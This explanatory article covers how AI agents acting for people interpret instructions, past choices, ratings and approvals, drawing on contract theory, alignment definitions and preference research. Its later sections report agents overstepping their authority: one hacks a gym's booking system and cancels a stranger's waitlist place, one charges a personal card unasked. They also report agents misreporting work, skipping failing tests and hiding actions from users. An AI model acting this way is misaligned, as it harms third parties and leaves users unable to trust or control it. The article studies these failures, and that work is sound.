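# Human signals as targets and checks for AI agents that act for people

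## What does an AI agent have to go on when it acts for someone?

An AI agent is a computer program, now usually running on a large language model, that acts for a person, for example by buying things, booking travel, writing messages or deleting files. To do this well, it needs some indication of what the person wants. People regularly give instructions, make choices that leave a record, rate results, and grant or refuse permission, and they sometimes mention what a task is for. Each of these is a signal, meaning something others can observe that bears on what the person wants. Economists, philosophers and AI developers disagree about whether an agent should satisfy signals, treat them as evidence of something further, or use them as checks on its actions.

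### Why every delegation is unfinished

Economists studied how people act for others long before AI agents existed. They call the person who hands over a task the principal and whoever carries it out the agent, so a homeowner is the principal of the estate agent who sells the house. Between humans, much of the trouble comes from the agent's own interests. The estate agent, for example, may prefer a quick sale to a good one. The textbook remedy is a "complete contingent contract", which fixes the agent's reward for every action in every circumstance. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) explains why people routinely fail to write one. Nobody can foresee every circumstance, thinking them all through takes more effort than it is worth, and some of what matters can't be observed or proved in court. The paper's example is a seemingly complete order for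 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday at $200. Neither side means the seller to owe peas after a hurricane has wiped out the crop, or the buyer to owe money for rotten ones, but the order doesn't say so.

Human agents fill most of these gaps unprompted. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield imagine a worker who earns a fixed sum for each box she carries across a room. Her contract doesn't mention vases, but she walks round one in her path because law, custom and her own sense of shame supply the missing term. A robot with a reward for each box and no other information ignores the vase. Language models learn much of this shared background from their training text, but that text contains almost nothing about any particular principal. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) argues that developers can't write the complete contract either, because it would need the right score for every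 possible pairing of an input with an output.

In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) call the result a new form of the principal-agent problem. Even if the AI agent has no interests of its own, things can go wrong simply because the principal cannot fully put her wishes into words.

### One traveller, five signals

In their example, a traveller asks an agent to buy the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington, D.C. The agent may pick an itinerary with an extremely long layover, which she would have ruled out if she had thought of it, and the ticket may be nonrefundable. Companies are already trying out agents that buy airline tickets, and Stoltz (2026), in *The Right and Wrong Way to Use AI Agents*, reports that United Airlines has banned them from booking on customers' behalf.

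Her instruction is a stated preference, meaning what a person says she wants. It gives the agent two cities and a wish for a low price. It leaves out when she must arrive, how long a layover she will accept, whether she has luggage, which card to charge, and how much extra she would pay to avoid a bad route. *Designing for Human-Agent Alignment* (Goyal, Chang and Terry, 2024) examines what a person and an agent would have to settle before the agent could sell a camera online. Its six headings include the agent's autonomy, its ethics and how far it keeps the person involved, and few people would think to cover all six in a one-line request.

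An agent can use a traveler's past bookings to infer her revealed preferences, meaning what her choices are taken to show she wants. If she has paid extra for a single stop on every long trip in five years, that suggests she hates layovers, but it might also mean that her employer was paying. Records also become outdated. In *SPEAR*, a position paper built around flight bookings, Long and Chilton (2026) describe a user who accepts a less convenient airport because it saves at least $100. If the agent stores that one-off trade-off and the user keeps accepting it, it can become a default for later trips on which a short ride to the airport matters more.

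The agent may also have the rating she gives afterwards. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) discuss something similar to ratings, the side-by-side comparisons of chatbot answers that developers collect for training. They note that a comparison doesn't record why someone preferred an answer or how strongly, and that developers' methods treat a deep moral commitment and a passing taste alike. A rating out of five stars gives more information about strength, but it doesn't show whether she took a star off for the layover or for the man in the next seat.

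A customer who delegates a purchase to an AI agent gives her approval before any money moves. When she clicks "buy" herself, everyone involved can see what she meant to purchase. Fourez (2026) observes in *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product* that her intent is less visible at the moment of the transaction once she delegates. Fourez works for Mastercard, which sells a product meant to address this problem. In November 2026, Mastercard and three partners had an agent search for, book and pay for a real flight. According to The Paypers' *Travelport, Mastercard complete live agentic flight booking*, the customer first approved the specific booking and the amount, and the payment would have stopped if the details had not matched. The booking was a demonstration, not a public launch, according to FinWave Japan's *Travelportなど4社、AIエージェントが航空券の検索・予約・決済・発券を完了* (2026).

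Finally, the agent can guess the purpose of her trip, perhaps from a calendar entry for her sister's wedding. This guess is the agent's own conclusion from signals, so it is less direct evidence than anything she said or did. Even when a person states the purpose, the agent may get the trip wrong. A reporter for The Business Times' *Last to board* told Tara, the assistant of the Indian travel company Ixigo, about a festival in Mumbai and asked to attend its first two days. Tara offered flights a week before the event. Ixigo's co-founder explained that the company had restricted the sources Tara could search, so its search for the festival dates failed.

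### What the agent might be aligned with

Getting an AI system to pursue what people want is called alignment, and "what people want" can mean several things. Gabriel (2020), a philosopher at the AI company DeepMind, distinguishes six of them in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, mainly for the case of one person and one agent. With a few more details in the traveller's story, each of the six would lead to a different ticket. Her sister marries in Washington on Saturday, and the cheapest flight lands on Sunday. She usually books the tightest connection, unaware of how many passengers miss it. She has a bad back and refuses to pamper it, whatever anyone tells her about the risks. The booking site still holds her employer's card, which she may use only for work.

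| The agent follows her... | meaning | and buys |
|---|---|---|
| instructions | what she tells it to do | the cheapest flight, which misses the wedding |
| intentions | what she means it to do | the cheapest flight that lands in time |
| revealed preferences | what her behaviour shows she prefers | the fastest route, with her usual tight connection |
| informed preferences | what she would want if rational and informed | a slightly slower route with a safer connection |
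| interests | what is objectively best for her | a flat bed in business class, on her employer's card |
| values | what it morally ought to do, by her lights or society's | the most comfortable seat she can pay for herself |

Gabriel finds a problem with each. An agent that follows instructions literally can give people what they asked for but didn't want, as happened to King Midas when he asked that everything he touched turn to gold. An agent that understands intentions avoids this, but people can form intentions based on bad information, or intend harm. Revealed preferences have the advantage that the data exist and economists know how to work with them. But they include the choices of addicts, and they cover only situations the person has actually faced, so the agent may have no relevant data in an emergency. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) makes the same point about clicks,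 which may not benefit the person who clicks or reflect her values.

Informed preferences correct for ignorance and poor reasoning, but nobody can observe them directly, and a well-informed person may still want to hurt herself. Some philosophers reply that reason also governs which ends are worth having, so that it would be irrational to spend one's life counting blades of grass. An agent could rely on this idea only if philosophers agreed enough on which ends are worth having, and Gabriel doubts that they do. Gabriel finds interests more promising, because most people accept that health, security and friendship are part of a good life. But the fact that stealing would serve someone's interests doesn't entitle her, or an agent acting for her, to steal.

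Gabriel therefore favours values, in the form of principles that give the principal some say but limit it. This raises the harder question of whose principles to use. In the table, it already matters whether "values" means the traveller's own view of company money or her employer's.

Developers have since had to choose positions on this list for their products. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave, describes helpfulness as caring about users' deep interests and intentions rather than "naive instruction-following or pleasing the user". This description spans two of Gabriel's rows. OpenAI leans more on instructions. According to *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI wants its models to follow a chain of command running through OpenAI, developers and users, and does not want them to choose which instructions to obey based on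 the company's own view of what is good for society. Both companies give an agent several principals, so a real travel agent program may answer to its maker and a booking site as well as to the traveller.

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2018) gives a much-used definition of alignment based on motive. In *Clarifying "AI Alignment"*, he calls an AI system A aligned with its operator H when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do." If the system buys apples because it thinks H likes them, but H prefers oranges, Christiano still counts it as aligned because it was only wrong about a fact. By the same standard, an agent that books a traveller a window seat because it mistakenly believes she likes one is aligned, while an agent that books it to earn a commission is not, even if she is delighted with the seat. Christiano used the narrower name "intent alignment" for this property in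 a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP.

Under this definition, an aligned agent would also try to follow the principal's wishes about how it finds out what she wants. It would decide whether to interrupt her with a question by weighing how much the decision matters, how sure it already is, and how annoying she would find the question. Christiano concedes that the definition is very imprecise. It is unclear how to apply words like "motive" to an AI system, and he considers "what H wants" even more problematic. Someone who adopts the definition must still choose a row of the table.

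### Target, evidence and check

Whichever row designers choose, they often have to express it in numbers, and two terms for doing so are easily confused. A utility function ranks the outcomes open to a person by giving each a number, higher for those she prefers. A reward function gives each outcome or action a number that the agent tries to make large. In reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error, the agent gradually shifts toward whatever brings a larger total reward. For an agent that buys flights, the reward could simply be the negative of the fare. The traveller's utility depends on the fare, but also on the hours in the airport, the wedding and her back. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield locate the alignment problem in this gap between the reward function that designers specify and what the people concerned value.

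A human signal can serve as a target, as evidence or as a check. It is a target, or objective, when designers build or train the agent to satisfy the signal itself, for example to get five-star ratings. It is evidence when the agent uses it to estimate a different target. It is a check when it can stop or correct an action and nobody has trained the agent to obtain it.

Targets, evidence and checks have to meet very different requirements. A target has to be right about every situation the agent could bring about, including odd ones that nobody had in mind, because the agent looks for the one that scores best. Evidence can be wrong fairly often, as long as it is more likely to appear when the person wants one thing than when she wants another, and further evidence can make up for its errors. A check only has to be right about the action at hand, but it has to come before the harm, and the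 agent must not be able to get around it by persuasion.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield borrow an example from economics of a signal that becomes less reliable once it is used as a target. The owner of a car repair shop can learn something about a mechanic from the number of repairs completed. But if the owner starts paying per repair, mechanics have a reason to tell customers that sound cars need work. The pay then rewards unnecessary repairs, and the owner can learn less about a mechanic from the count.

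The traveller's rating is open to the same abuse. An agent trying to maximise its star rating could ask for the rating as soon as the confirmation arrives, before she has noticed the layover, or describe a night in the airport as a free stopover. The rating is useful evidence for her next trip if she knew enough to judge the booking. Long and Chilton contrast a message that only confirms the flight with one that also gives the price and says that it lands 30 minutes after the deadline she set. A rating that follows the fuller message is better informed. It is still useless as a check on the booking, because by then she has a nonrefundable ticket.

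Her approval has almost the opposite strengths. It comes in time to stop the purchase, but it is weak evidence because a yes may mean only that she was busy, and a no doesn't show what was wrong. Using her approval as a target would, by definition, stop it from being a check. The definition makes sense because an agent trained to collect approvals does better by leaving the layover out of its summary.

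Taken literally, her instruction is the wrong target, but it is still the best single piece of evidence the agent has, since price was the one thing she thought worth mentioning. Part of an instruction can also work as a check. If she has told the agent to book without asking only when the fare is under $400, a payment system can hold back payment for anything more expensive. Her past bookings can't serve as a check, and an agent that took them as its target would repeat her missed connections. The agent's guess at her purpose may come closest to the right target, but it can never be a check, because the agent making the guess is the one that might be mistaken.

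Even a good check covers only part of what an agent does. In one of Long and Chilton's cases, a user tells an agent to book a conference flight. The agent finds that the company payment account has expired, charges the user's personal card without asking, and reports that all is set. The user had authorised a flight but no particular way of paying for it. A check also has to work when the agent is sure of its reasoning, which is why Anthropic asks its models not to undermine people with the proper authority who tell them to stop an action.

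Mastercard's comparison of payment with approval would catch a swapped flight or an inflated fare, but not the long layover if the traveller had approved the itinerary without noticing it. Fourez also expects more autonomous purchases, in which nobody looks at the basket before the agent pays. The system then holds a record of what the user authorised beforehand, and the merchant can decide whether to ask for confirmation. If the traveller had authorised the cheapest flight to Washington and set no other conditions, the ticket with the long layover would match the record.

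## Why can an agent do what was asked and still not do what was wanted?

An agent can carry out an instruction and still disappoint the person who gave it in two ways. The goal may leave out something the person cares about, as the request for the cheapest flight to Washington left out the hours in airports. Or the goal may be right, but the agent may reach it by a means the person would have ruled out, as when an agent booking a conference flight charged the user's personal card without asking. Better information about what a person values helps more with the first problem than the second, because an agent can know exactly what someone wants without having permission to get it in a particular way.

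### What a missing attribute costs

Suppose the traveller's utility for a ticket is minus its price, minus $15 for every hour the journey takes. The agent finds two flights.

| Flight | Price | Hours | Her utility | Score on price alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $900 | 24 | −900 − 360 = −1,260 | −900 |
| B | $780 | 61 | −780 − 915 = −1,695 | −780 |

An agent that knows only about price picks B, which leaves her $435 worse off by her own reckoning. B saves her $120 but adds 37 hours, so the agent has in effect sold her time for about $3.24 an hour. The agent's search worked well, and a better search could leave her even worse off. If the agent also found a 90-hour ticket for $775, it would switch to that one and her utility would fall to −2,125.

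She could fix this case by mentioning the $15, but her instruction would still leave out other things. Professional designers have the same trouble. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield recall that OpenAI rewarded a learning system for the points it earned in a boat-racing video game. The system got a high score by circling a group of targets and never finished the race.

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) worked out when such an omission is certain to do damage. In their model, the state of the world is a list of attributes, and the person wants more of each. Resources are limited, so past some point more of one attribute means less of another. The person can include only some of these attributes in the agent's goal. The agent then changes the world gradually, within what is physically possible, until its score on that goal can go no higher. They assume nothing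 else about how the agent works, so the results apply however capable it is.

Their first result is that if this process settles down, every attribute missing from the goal ends up at its lowest possible value. If the agent stopped while an omitted attribute was still above its minimum, it could lower that attribute slightly and spend the freed resources on an attribute in its goal. That would raise its score, so the score could not have been at its maximum. This happens because the agent uses every resource it can reach, even if it isn't hostile to the things its goal leaves out.

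That may still leave the person better off if she cares a great deal about the attributes she named. But the main theorem gives two conditions under which the agent eventually drives her utility down to any level, however low. Moving the world far enough in any direction must always lead to a state that is either impossible or bad for her, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. Formally, the first condition is that, for every level of utility, the set of possible states that give her at least that much is closed and bounded. When this first condition doesn't hold, there is some incomplete goal that an agent can pursue to the limit without ruining her. Diminishing returns are roughly enough to meet it. If each extra unit of an attribute adds less and less to her utility for the resources it uses, trades that were worthwhile at the start eventually stop being so,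 but the agent keeps making them.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a system that recommends posts to users. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and their utility is the sum of the four. The squares of these amounts can add up to at most 100. The best mix has 5 of each, for a total utility of 20. A system that maximizes only revenue and engagement quality ends with about 7.07 of each and none of the other two, for a total of about 14.1. More worryingly, if it starts with plenty of diversity and well-being, utility rises at first before levelling off and falling, so anyone who judged the goal by its early results would conclude that it worked.

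Buying a plane ticket is a mild case. The agent chooses once from a list, and the layovers on offer are only so long, so the traveller's loss is limited. The theorem is more troubling for an agent with a standing goal and wide powers, such as one that manages a household's money for years. It also depends on there being trade-offs between the attributes. If the cheapest flight were always the fastest, leaving travel time out of the goal would do no harm.

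### Two remedies and an older literature

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that either of two changes can make the agent useful again. One is to have it keep every omitted attribute unchanged. Any gain in its score then benefits the person, because nothing else has changed. An agent with this restriction could look for a lower fare only among journeys of about 24 hours, so it would reject flight B. But this requires identifying every attribute to keep unchanged, and nobody has written down the long list of things a person didn't mention.

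Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield raised a further problem in 2018 with their example of a worker carrying boxes past a vase. If the boxes contain medical equipment for trauma patients, nobody minds a broken vase. But if the vase is sacred to those patients, they may mind very much. A rule against disturbing anything gets one of these cases wrong, and the agent can't tell when the rule is wrong without knowing something about the people involved.

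The other remedy is to let the person review the agent's work at regular intervals, and change its goal or switch it off. Reviews alone guarantee very little. In the worst case, before the first review, the agent destroys a large amount of something she didn't mention for a tiny gain in its score. The only safe policy is then to switch it off at once, which gains her nothing. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that the agent sacrifices omitted attributes only as far as this helps the ones its score includes. Under this assumption, the person can make steady progress. She names the attributes she currently cares about most, relative to the resources they use, and lets the agent take a small step. Near the starting point, any improvement in its score also makes her better off. She then looks at the new situation and names the attributes again.

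The traveller can correct the agent as it works only if it changes the world slowly enough for her to react and doesn't interfere with her ability to redirect it. Buying a nonrefundable ticket gives her no time to react, since the whole change happens in one step. She would have to see some options before the agent paid. Her instruction would then no longer be a fixed target, because she could revise it, and each revision would give the agent new evidence of what she wanted. Her ability to switch the agent off would also serve as a check on it.

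Each remedy guarantees only an improvement on the starting point, not the best possible result. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell concede that each is hard to build, but they prove that combining the two does better. The agent trades only between the attribute the person currently cares about most and the one she cares about least, holds all the others fixed, and repeats this after each review. Her utility then rises to the highest level the world allows. The combination requires the assumptions of both remedies, and the person must also know how much she cares about every attribute on the list.

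Economists had already studied much of this problem in contracts. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare the reasons contracts have gaps with the reasons AI systems' goals do. For example, terms that no court could verify correspond to things that nobody yet knows how to teach a machine to recognise. Some contracts are incomplete on purpose because both sides expect to know more later and plan to renegotiate, which resembles reviewing an AI system's goals regularly. They conclude that designers should plan around such gaps and stop treating each one as a mistake.

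An AI agent has no interests of its own to protect, but some argue that a conflict of interest still arises whenever its goal differs from what the person wants, because each can then succeed by its own measure at the other's expense.

In a 1991 paper on contract theory, Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed that when only part of a job can be measured, a strong reward for that part draws effort away from the rest. A school may therefore do better to pay teachers a fixed salary than to pay them by test scores. Similarly, the traveller might do better to ask for a reasonable fare than for the cheapest one. If the agent considers both fares reasonable, it has no reason to use up 37 hours of her time to save the last $120.

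### The waiting list

In 2026 Andrew Bird, who heads AI at an Australian software company, asked an agent to handle what he considered a chore, booking him into a popular Pilates class. AI Incident Database's *Andrew Bird* dates the event to 30 April, and the Australian broadcaster ABC made it public on 10 August. Bird was using OpenClaw, a program that lets people hand tasks to a language model, in this case Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. According to Press.lv's *«Он хотел помочь». ИИ-агент взломал сайт фитнес-клуба*, which carries the BBC's reporting, he had already used OpenClaw for his email, calendar and restaurant bookings.

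The agent found a weakness in the gym's booking software that let it reserve classes further ahead than the gym's rules allow. Later, Bird was fourth on the waiting list for another class. According to Fox News, he asked whether the agent could move him to the top, but did not tell it to remove anyone. The agent found a second weakness and tested it by cancelling the place of the stranger who was first on the list. The cancellation went through, and Bird moved up to third.

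Bird asked the agent to undo this. It apologized and replied, "I have no way to restore them," according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI agent tasked with booking a gym class hacks system*. The stranger would have to join the list again. Bird had the agent draft a message to warn the software's maker about the weakness, and this time it sent him the draft for approval first. He wrote on his blog that the bot had been helpful, not malicious, according to OODA Loop's *AI agent hacks gym to get its user a spot*.

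These accounts rest on what Bird said and on the messages ABC quoted. Anthropic did not comment, the booking company declined to discuss security, and Bird has since deleted his post. Engadget's *An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system* remarks that some stories about unruly agents feel like marketing, since they suggest the technology is powerful. The Australian government's cyber agency still issued a public notice about the report the next day, linking the case to the risk of "goal misalignment" (ASD, 2026). That description is slightly odd, because Bird did want to move up the list but objected to how the agent did it.

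Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) treats the episode as overreach, a useful word for any action outside what the principal authorised, whether or not it does further harm. An economist might reply that overreach is only another missing attribute, and that Bird's goal should have included a term for other people's bookings. That would have stopped the agent in this case, but it would also have implied that a large enough gain for Bird could justify sacrificing someone else's booking. The traveller does trade hours for dollars at some rate, but Bird had no such rate for a stranger's place, which wasn't his to trade. The outcome alone doesn't show overreach either, because Bird would also have moved from fourth to third if the person at the head of the list had dropped out, and nobody would have complained.

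A more careful request would probably have saved the stranger's place. The Fox News column suggests telling the agent to use only the options normally available to the user, and not to change anyone else's reservation. Adding this takes little effort, but Engadget's reporter finds it absurd that anyone should have to ask for a gym class "without hacking anything or kicking anyone off of a waiting list". Such an instruction also only guards against a failure that someone has already seen. A human assistant would not have needed it, for the same reason that the worker with the boxes walks round the vase.

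*AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans* (Tuquero, 2026) includes two experts' reasons why an agent might not do what was wanted. Maarten Sap of Carnegie Mellon University points out that developers train language models to follow users' instructions, which can conflict with other things people expect of them, such as not breaking into systems. His colleague Vincent Conitzer adds that developers train some agents to be very persistent and sometimes set them impossible tasks, and that agents have responded by looking for ways to cheat. Bird's request was nearly impossible, because the only legitimate way to move up a waiting list is to wait.

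### How often agents overstep

A single case can't show whether overreach is common. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces AuthorizationBench, a test that measures overreach separately from harm. In the paper's opening example, a user asks her agent which emails she could archive or delete. The agent makes a list, but it also archives several threads and deletes a handful of promotions. She had only asked for suggestions, but because she lost nothing of value, a test for damage would pass the agent.

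Each task in AuthorizationBench has an "authorization contract" made up of the instruction, the criteria for completing it, and a list of actions the instruction doesn't authorise. A run counts as complete if it meets at least one criterion and as overreach if the agent takes at least one listed action, so the same run can be both. In one task, the principal asks the agent to diagnose a programming error and consult a forum. The agent uses the principal's account to post a reply there containing confidential code, and then reports the correct fix.

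Zhang and colleagues started from 44 documented cases in which agents had exceeded their instructions. They varied the setting, the stakes and the pressures on the agent to get 286 tasks, in fields from travel to healthcare. They ran four models (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3) at low and high reasoning effort in three software frameworks for agents, for a total of 6,864 runs. Unlike Bird's request, every task could be finished without overreach, and nothing blocked the unauthorised action. A simulated principal answered the agent's questions and otherwise stayed silent.

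The agents overreached in 19.2% of runs, with rates from 10.5% to 26.6% across the 24 combinations of model, effort and framework. The rate was almost the same in completed runs, at 19.1%, so finishing the task did not indicate that an agent had avoided overreach.

Zhang and colleagues read too much into their result when they write that a user who delegates five tasks can expect an agent to go beyond what she authorised in one of them. They built their tasks from situations in which agents had already gone wrong, and added a pressure to overstep to each one, such as a forbidden shortcut that takes fewer steps than the permitted route. Ordinary errands presumably put less pressure on agents. The count could also be too low for these tasks, because it includes only the actions listed for each task, and agents may have overstepped in unlisted ways. An AI judge scored the runs, and it agreed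 with a human annotator on overreach in 97 of 100.

Agents overstepped about as often at high reasoning effort (19.1%) as at low effort (19.3%), which suggests that they didn't overstep because they had thought too little about the request. With more effort, some combinations improved by up to 5.9 percentage points and others got worse by up to 5.6, but none of these changes was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

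The agents were also no more careful when an unauthorised action would do direct harm, taking it in 17.9% of runs compared with 20.8% when it wouldn't, a difference that could be due to chance. In matched tasks, ordinary pressures led them to take unauthorised actions more often (23.5%) than planted malicious text did (17.6%). Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers' safety training may teach models to avoid harmful outcomes more than to stay within their instructions, which would fit both findings.

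Agents overreached less often in runs where they consulted the principal before finishing. These made up 31.8% of runs, and agents overreached in 14.0% of them, compared with 21.6% of the others. The difference was in the same direction for every model and framework, and the association remained after adjustment for model, framework, reasoning effort and field. This doesn't prove that asking prevents overreach. Agents may ask more often in tasks where the limit is easy to see, or a generally cautious model may both ask more and overstep less. The simulated principal also knew exactly what she wanted and refused every forbidden action the agent proposed, whereas real people get tired of permission prompts and change their minds. Zhang and colleagues therefore say that studies with real people are needed before anyone treats the link as causal.

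### What users report

AuthorizationBench tests failures that its designers chose in advance, whereas *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues at Microsoft, 2026) starts from users' complaints. The researchers collected 163,487 posts written between January 2025 and June 2026 in eight Reddit communities about AI tools. They looked for cases in which an agent handled a task in a way its user didn't expect, and left out cases in which it lacked the skill. A language model helped them find categories and then label the posts. It identified 4,367 posts that described a failure, many of them more than one, for a total of 6,623 failures in 23 categories and seven groups.

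| Group of failures | Share of reports | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping and use of resources | 29.0% | runs on long after progress has stopped |
| Adherence to instructions and plans | 26.8% | ignores an explicit instruction |
| Misrepresentation | 17.3% | reports work it never did |
| Limits of its authority | 15.7% | takes a serious step without asking |
| Social norms | 6.8% | gives in to the user against the evidence |
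| Exposure of information | 2.5% | reveals customers' names |
| Deceptive optimisation | 1.9% | passes the check and misses the point |

An incomplete goal explains the last row well. For example, one user asked an agent to make failing software tests pass, and the agent marked them to be skipped. Overreach makes up most of the group on authority. But neither an incomplete goal nor overreach describes the two largest categories in the adherence group, which together account for 24.5% of all reports. In those cases, the agent didn't follow an explicit instruction, or it departed from the expected course, often a plan the user had already approved. A fuller statement of what the user wanted would not obviously have helped, since the agent didn't follow the one it had.

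These shares describe complaints, and Mittal and colleagues warn against reading them as failure rates. People post about what annoys or alarms them, and most of the larger communities they drew on are for programmers. Fewer than 3% of the posts described a failure, but that figure is also a poor measure of how often agents fail, because a post is not a delegated task and the labelling method missed about a third of the failures that human readers found.

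To learn how common the failures are, Mittal and colleagues surveyed 73 experienced users. Each read short scenarios for five categories and said whether the same thing had happened to them. The answers bore no relation to the Reddit ranking. For example, 1.4% of the Reddit reports described agents giving in to the user against the evidence, yet 15 of the 17 people who rated that category said they had experienced it. Unprompted memory was also a poor guide, since only 36 of the 73 users could describe a specific failure of the relevant kind before they saw the scenarios.

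Only 14 to 17 people in the survey rated each category. More than three quarters of the participants worked in software engineering or research, so the results are weak evidence about people who use agents for tasks such as booking a holiday. Neither method can count failures that users never noticed. This probably matters most for overreach, because participants rated the most serious failures as the hardest to spot. They rated getting round security controls as the most severe failure, at an average of 4.24 out of 5, and asking for permission too often at 1.93. An agent that consults its principal more may irritate her, but these users considered that a minor problem.

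### Overreach that is not a misunderstanding

Bird's agent promptly told him what it had done, and its published messages don't show whether it had any indication that he would object. In other cases, the agent had good reason to know the user would object. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a list kept by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, contains 44 incidents in which agents took steps clearly against the user's intention. AuthorizationBench grew out of a different set of 44 cases.

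METR grades each incident on how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task, and on what it did to avoid detection. Of the 44 incidents, 25 involved both overreach and deception. In 5 of them, the agent took active steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. More detailed instructions are unlikely to prevent this, because the agent already has the information and acts against it. Outside monitoring is more promising, because none of the agents effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs. METR therefore concludes that routine monitoring could have caught every case.

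The list can't show how often agents do this. METR took 18 incidents from its own tests. It picked the most interesting ones after a quick look through more than 100 solutions it judged to be cheating. Another 21 come from Anthropic's published reports on its models, 3 come from an OpenAI blog post, and companies shared the other 2 anonymously. Anthropic's large share may be due more to how much it publishes than to how its models behave. METR also warns that companies may have had much more severe incidents that they missed or did not report.

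## Do people's choices tell an agent more than their instructions?

An agent that knowingly acts against its principal needs monitoring more than information, but many errands go wrong because the agent has a poor idea of what the person wants. Its main sources are usually what the person has told it and what they have chosen in the past. Economists have traditionally trusted choices more, because buying something costs money and saying something doesn't. When Ellis and Huang compared the two using AI agents, choices did only slightly better, and other research describes conditions in which choices are badly misleading.

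### What a choice can reveal

The economist Paul Samuelson introduced the theory of revealed preference in 1938. Theories of demand at the time assumed that shoppers maximised their utility, which nobody could measure, so Samuelson proposed to start from their purchases instead. If a shopper buys one basket of goods when she could have afforded another, she reveals that she prefers the first. As long as she doesn't later choose the second when she could afford either, an economist can predict much about her other purchases without considering her thoughts or feelings.

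Suppose the traveller sees both flights from the earlier example and chooses A, which costs $900 and takes 24 hours, over B, which is cheaper but much slower. An hour of her time must then be worth at least $3.24 to her, the amount that the agent that knew only about price saved for each extra hour of travel. If she then turns down a third ticket that costs $1,020 and takes 18 hours, an hour is worth at most $20 to her. If she values every hour about equally, the agent can now rule out many itineraries she has never seen, even if she doesn't know her own rate and never thought to mention layovers.

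This reasoning assumes that she picked A because it was better for her. In *Rational Fools*, Amartya Sen (1977) attacked the idea that people always act in their own interest. He described two kinds of exception: sympathy, in which another person's welfare affects one's own, and commitment, in which someone acts on a duty or principle even though another option would be better for them. A choice may therefore be "a compromise among a variety of considerations", in a line quoted in *Amartya Sen's commitments* (2012), and her own welfare may be only one of them.

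The traveller might stop in Cleveland every December to visit her late husband's mother, whom she doesn't much like. Her bookings show that she regularly pays extra to stop there, but not why. An agent with only those bookings might suggest Cleveland for a holiday, or keep routing her through it after her mother-in-law has died. She could prevent both mistakes with one sentence explaining the visits.

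Sen's remedy was a richer account of preference that includes "metarankings", or rankings of the rankings a person might have. A smoker can prefer a cigarette to no cigarette and still wish she had the opposite preference. Her purchases reveal only her preference for the cigarette. Habit and error cause simpler problems. The traveller may use the same airline every time because the website remembers her password, and her tight connections are a mistake.

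### The same person, asked two ways

Choices also depend on how someone asks for them. In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) ran three experiments with pairs of bets. One bet in each pair had a high chance of a modest prize, and the other had a lower chance of a bigger one. People chose the bet they preferred from each pair and later put a price on each bet separately. Those who had chosen the safer bet often put a higher price on the riskier one.

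| | Bet A | Bet B |
|---|---|---|
| Win | 1,600 points, 11 chances in 36 | 400 points, 35 chances in 36 |
| Lose | 150 points, 25 chances in 36 | 100 points, 1 chance in 36 |
| Average result | about 385 points | about 386 points |
| Times he chose it | 0 out of 3 | 3 out of 3 |
| His three bids | 500, 650, 550 | 400, 400, 400 |

The bets are worth almost the same on average, so either preference would be reasonable. But the student always chose B over A, even though he valued A at least 100 points higher whenever he priced them. When Lichtenstein asked whether he was satisfied with his bids and choices, he said he was.

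Lichtenstein and Slovic attribute the reversal to how people work out a price. People start from the amount they could win and adjust it downward for the odds and the possible loss, so the price depends mostly on the size of the prize. A choice between two bets has no such starting point. Lichtenstein and Slovic found the reversals again in Las Vegas, including for bets that lose money on average (*Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*).

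An agent that asks the traveller how much she would pay to avoid a long layover could therefore reach a different conclusion from one that shows her two tickets, even on the same afternoon. The woman who stops in Cleveland has definite reasons that her bookings don't show, but the student may have had no settled ranking of the two bets to uncover.

### Thirteen lotteries and a prompt

Ellis and Huang recruited American adults online in early 2026 and had each choose one lottery from each of 13 pairs. Two of the pairs were easy, five were hard, and six tested for well-known inconsistencies in how people handle risk. Each subject then wrote a prompt telling an AI agent how to choose lotteries for them. They had at least a minute to write it and could look back at their 13 choices. The researchers dropped six people whose prompts contained no useful information (one wrote "select A") and 23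 who had pasted in text, leaving 267.

For each subject, the researchers gave the 13 choices to one agent and the prompt to another, both running on Claude Opus 4.5. The agents then chose from 13 new pairs similar to the first set. The subject chose from the same new pairs, without knowing that the researchers would use the answers to score the agents. Each subject's bonus depended on a randomly drawn decision that one of the agents might have made, so subjects had a reason to take the prompt seriously.

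| What the agent had to go on | Later choices it matched |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the subject | 65% |
| Two of the easy choices | 68% |
| The subject's own prompt | 71% |
| A prompt that Claude wrote from the 13 choices | 73% |
| All 13 choices | 74% |

The three-point gap between prompts and choices is very unlikely to be chance, but it amounts to about 0.4 of a choice in 13. It looks more important next to the baseline in the first row, where an agent that knew nothing about a subject matched 65% of choices. The prompt added six points to that, and the choices added nine. Two choices worked as well as the prompt if they came from the hard pairs or the pairs that tested for inconsistencies. Easy choices helped less, presumably because nearly everybody makes the same ones. A standard economic model of risk-taking, fitted to the same 13 choices, matched 75%, so the AI agent was not unusually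 good at learning from choices.

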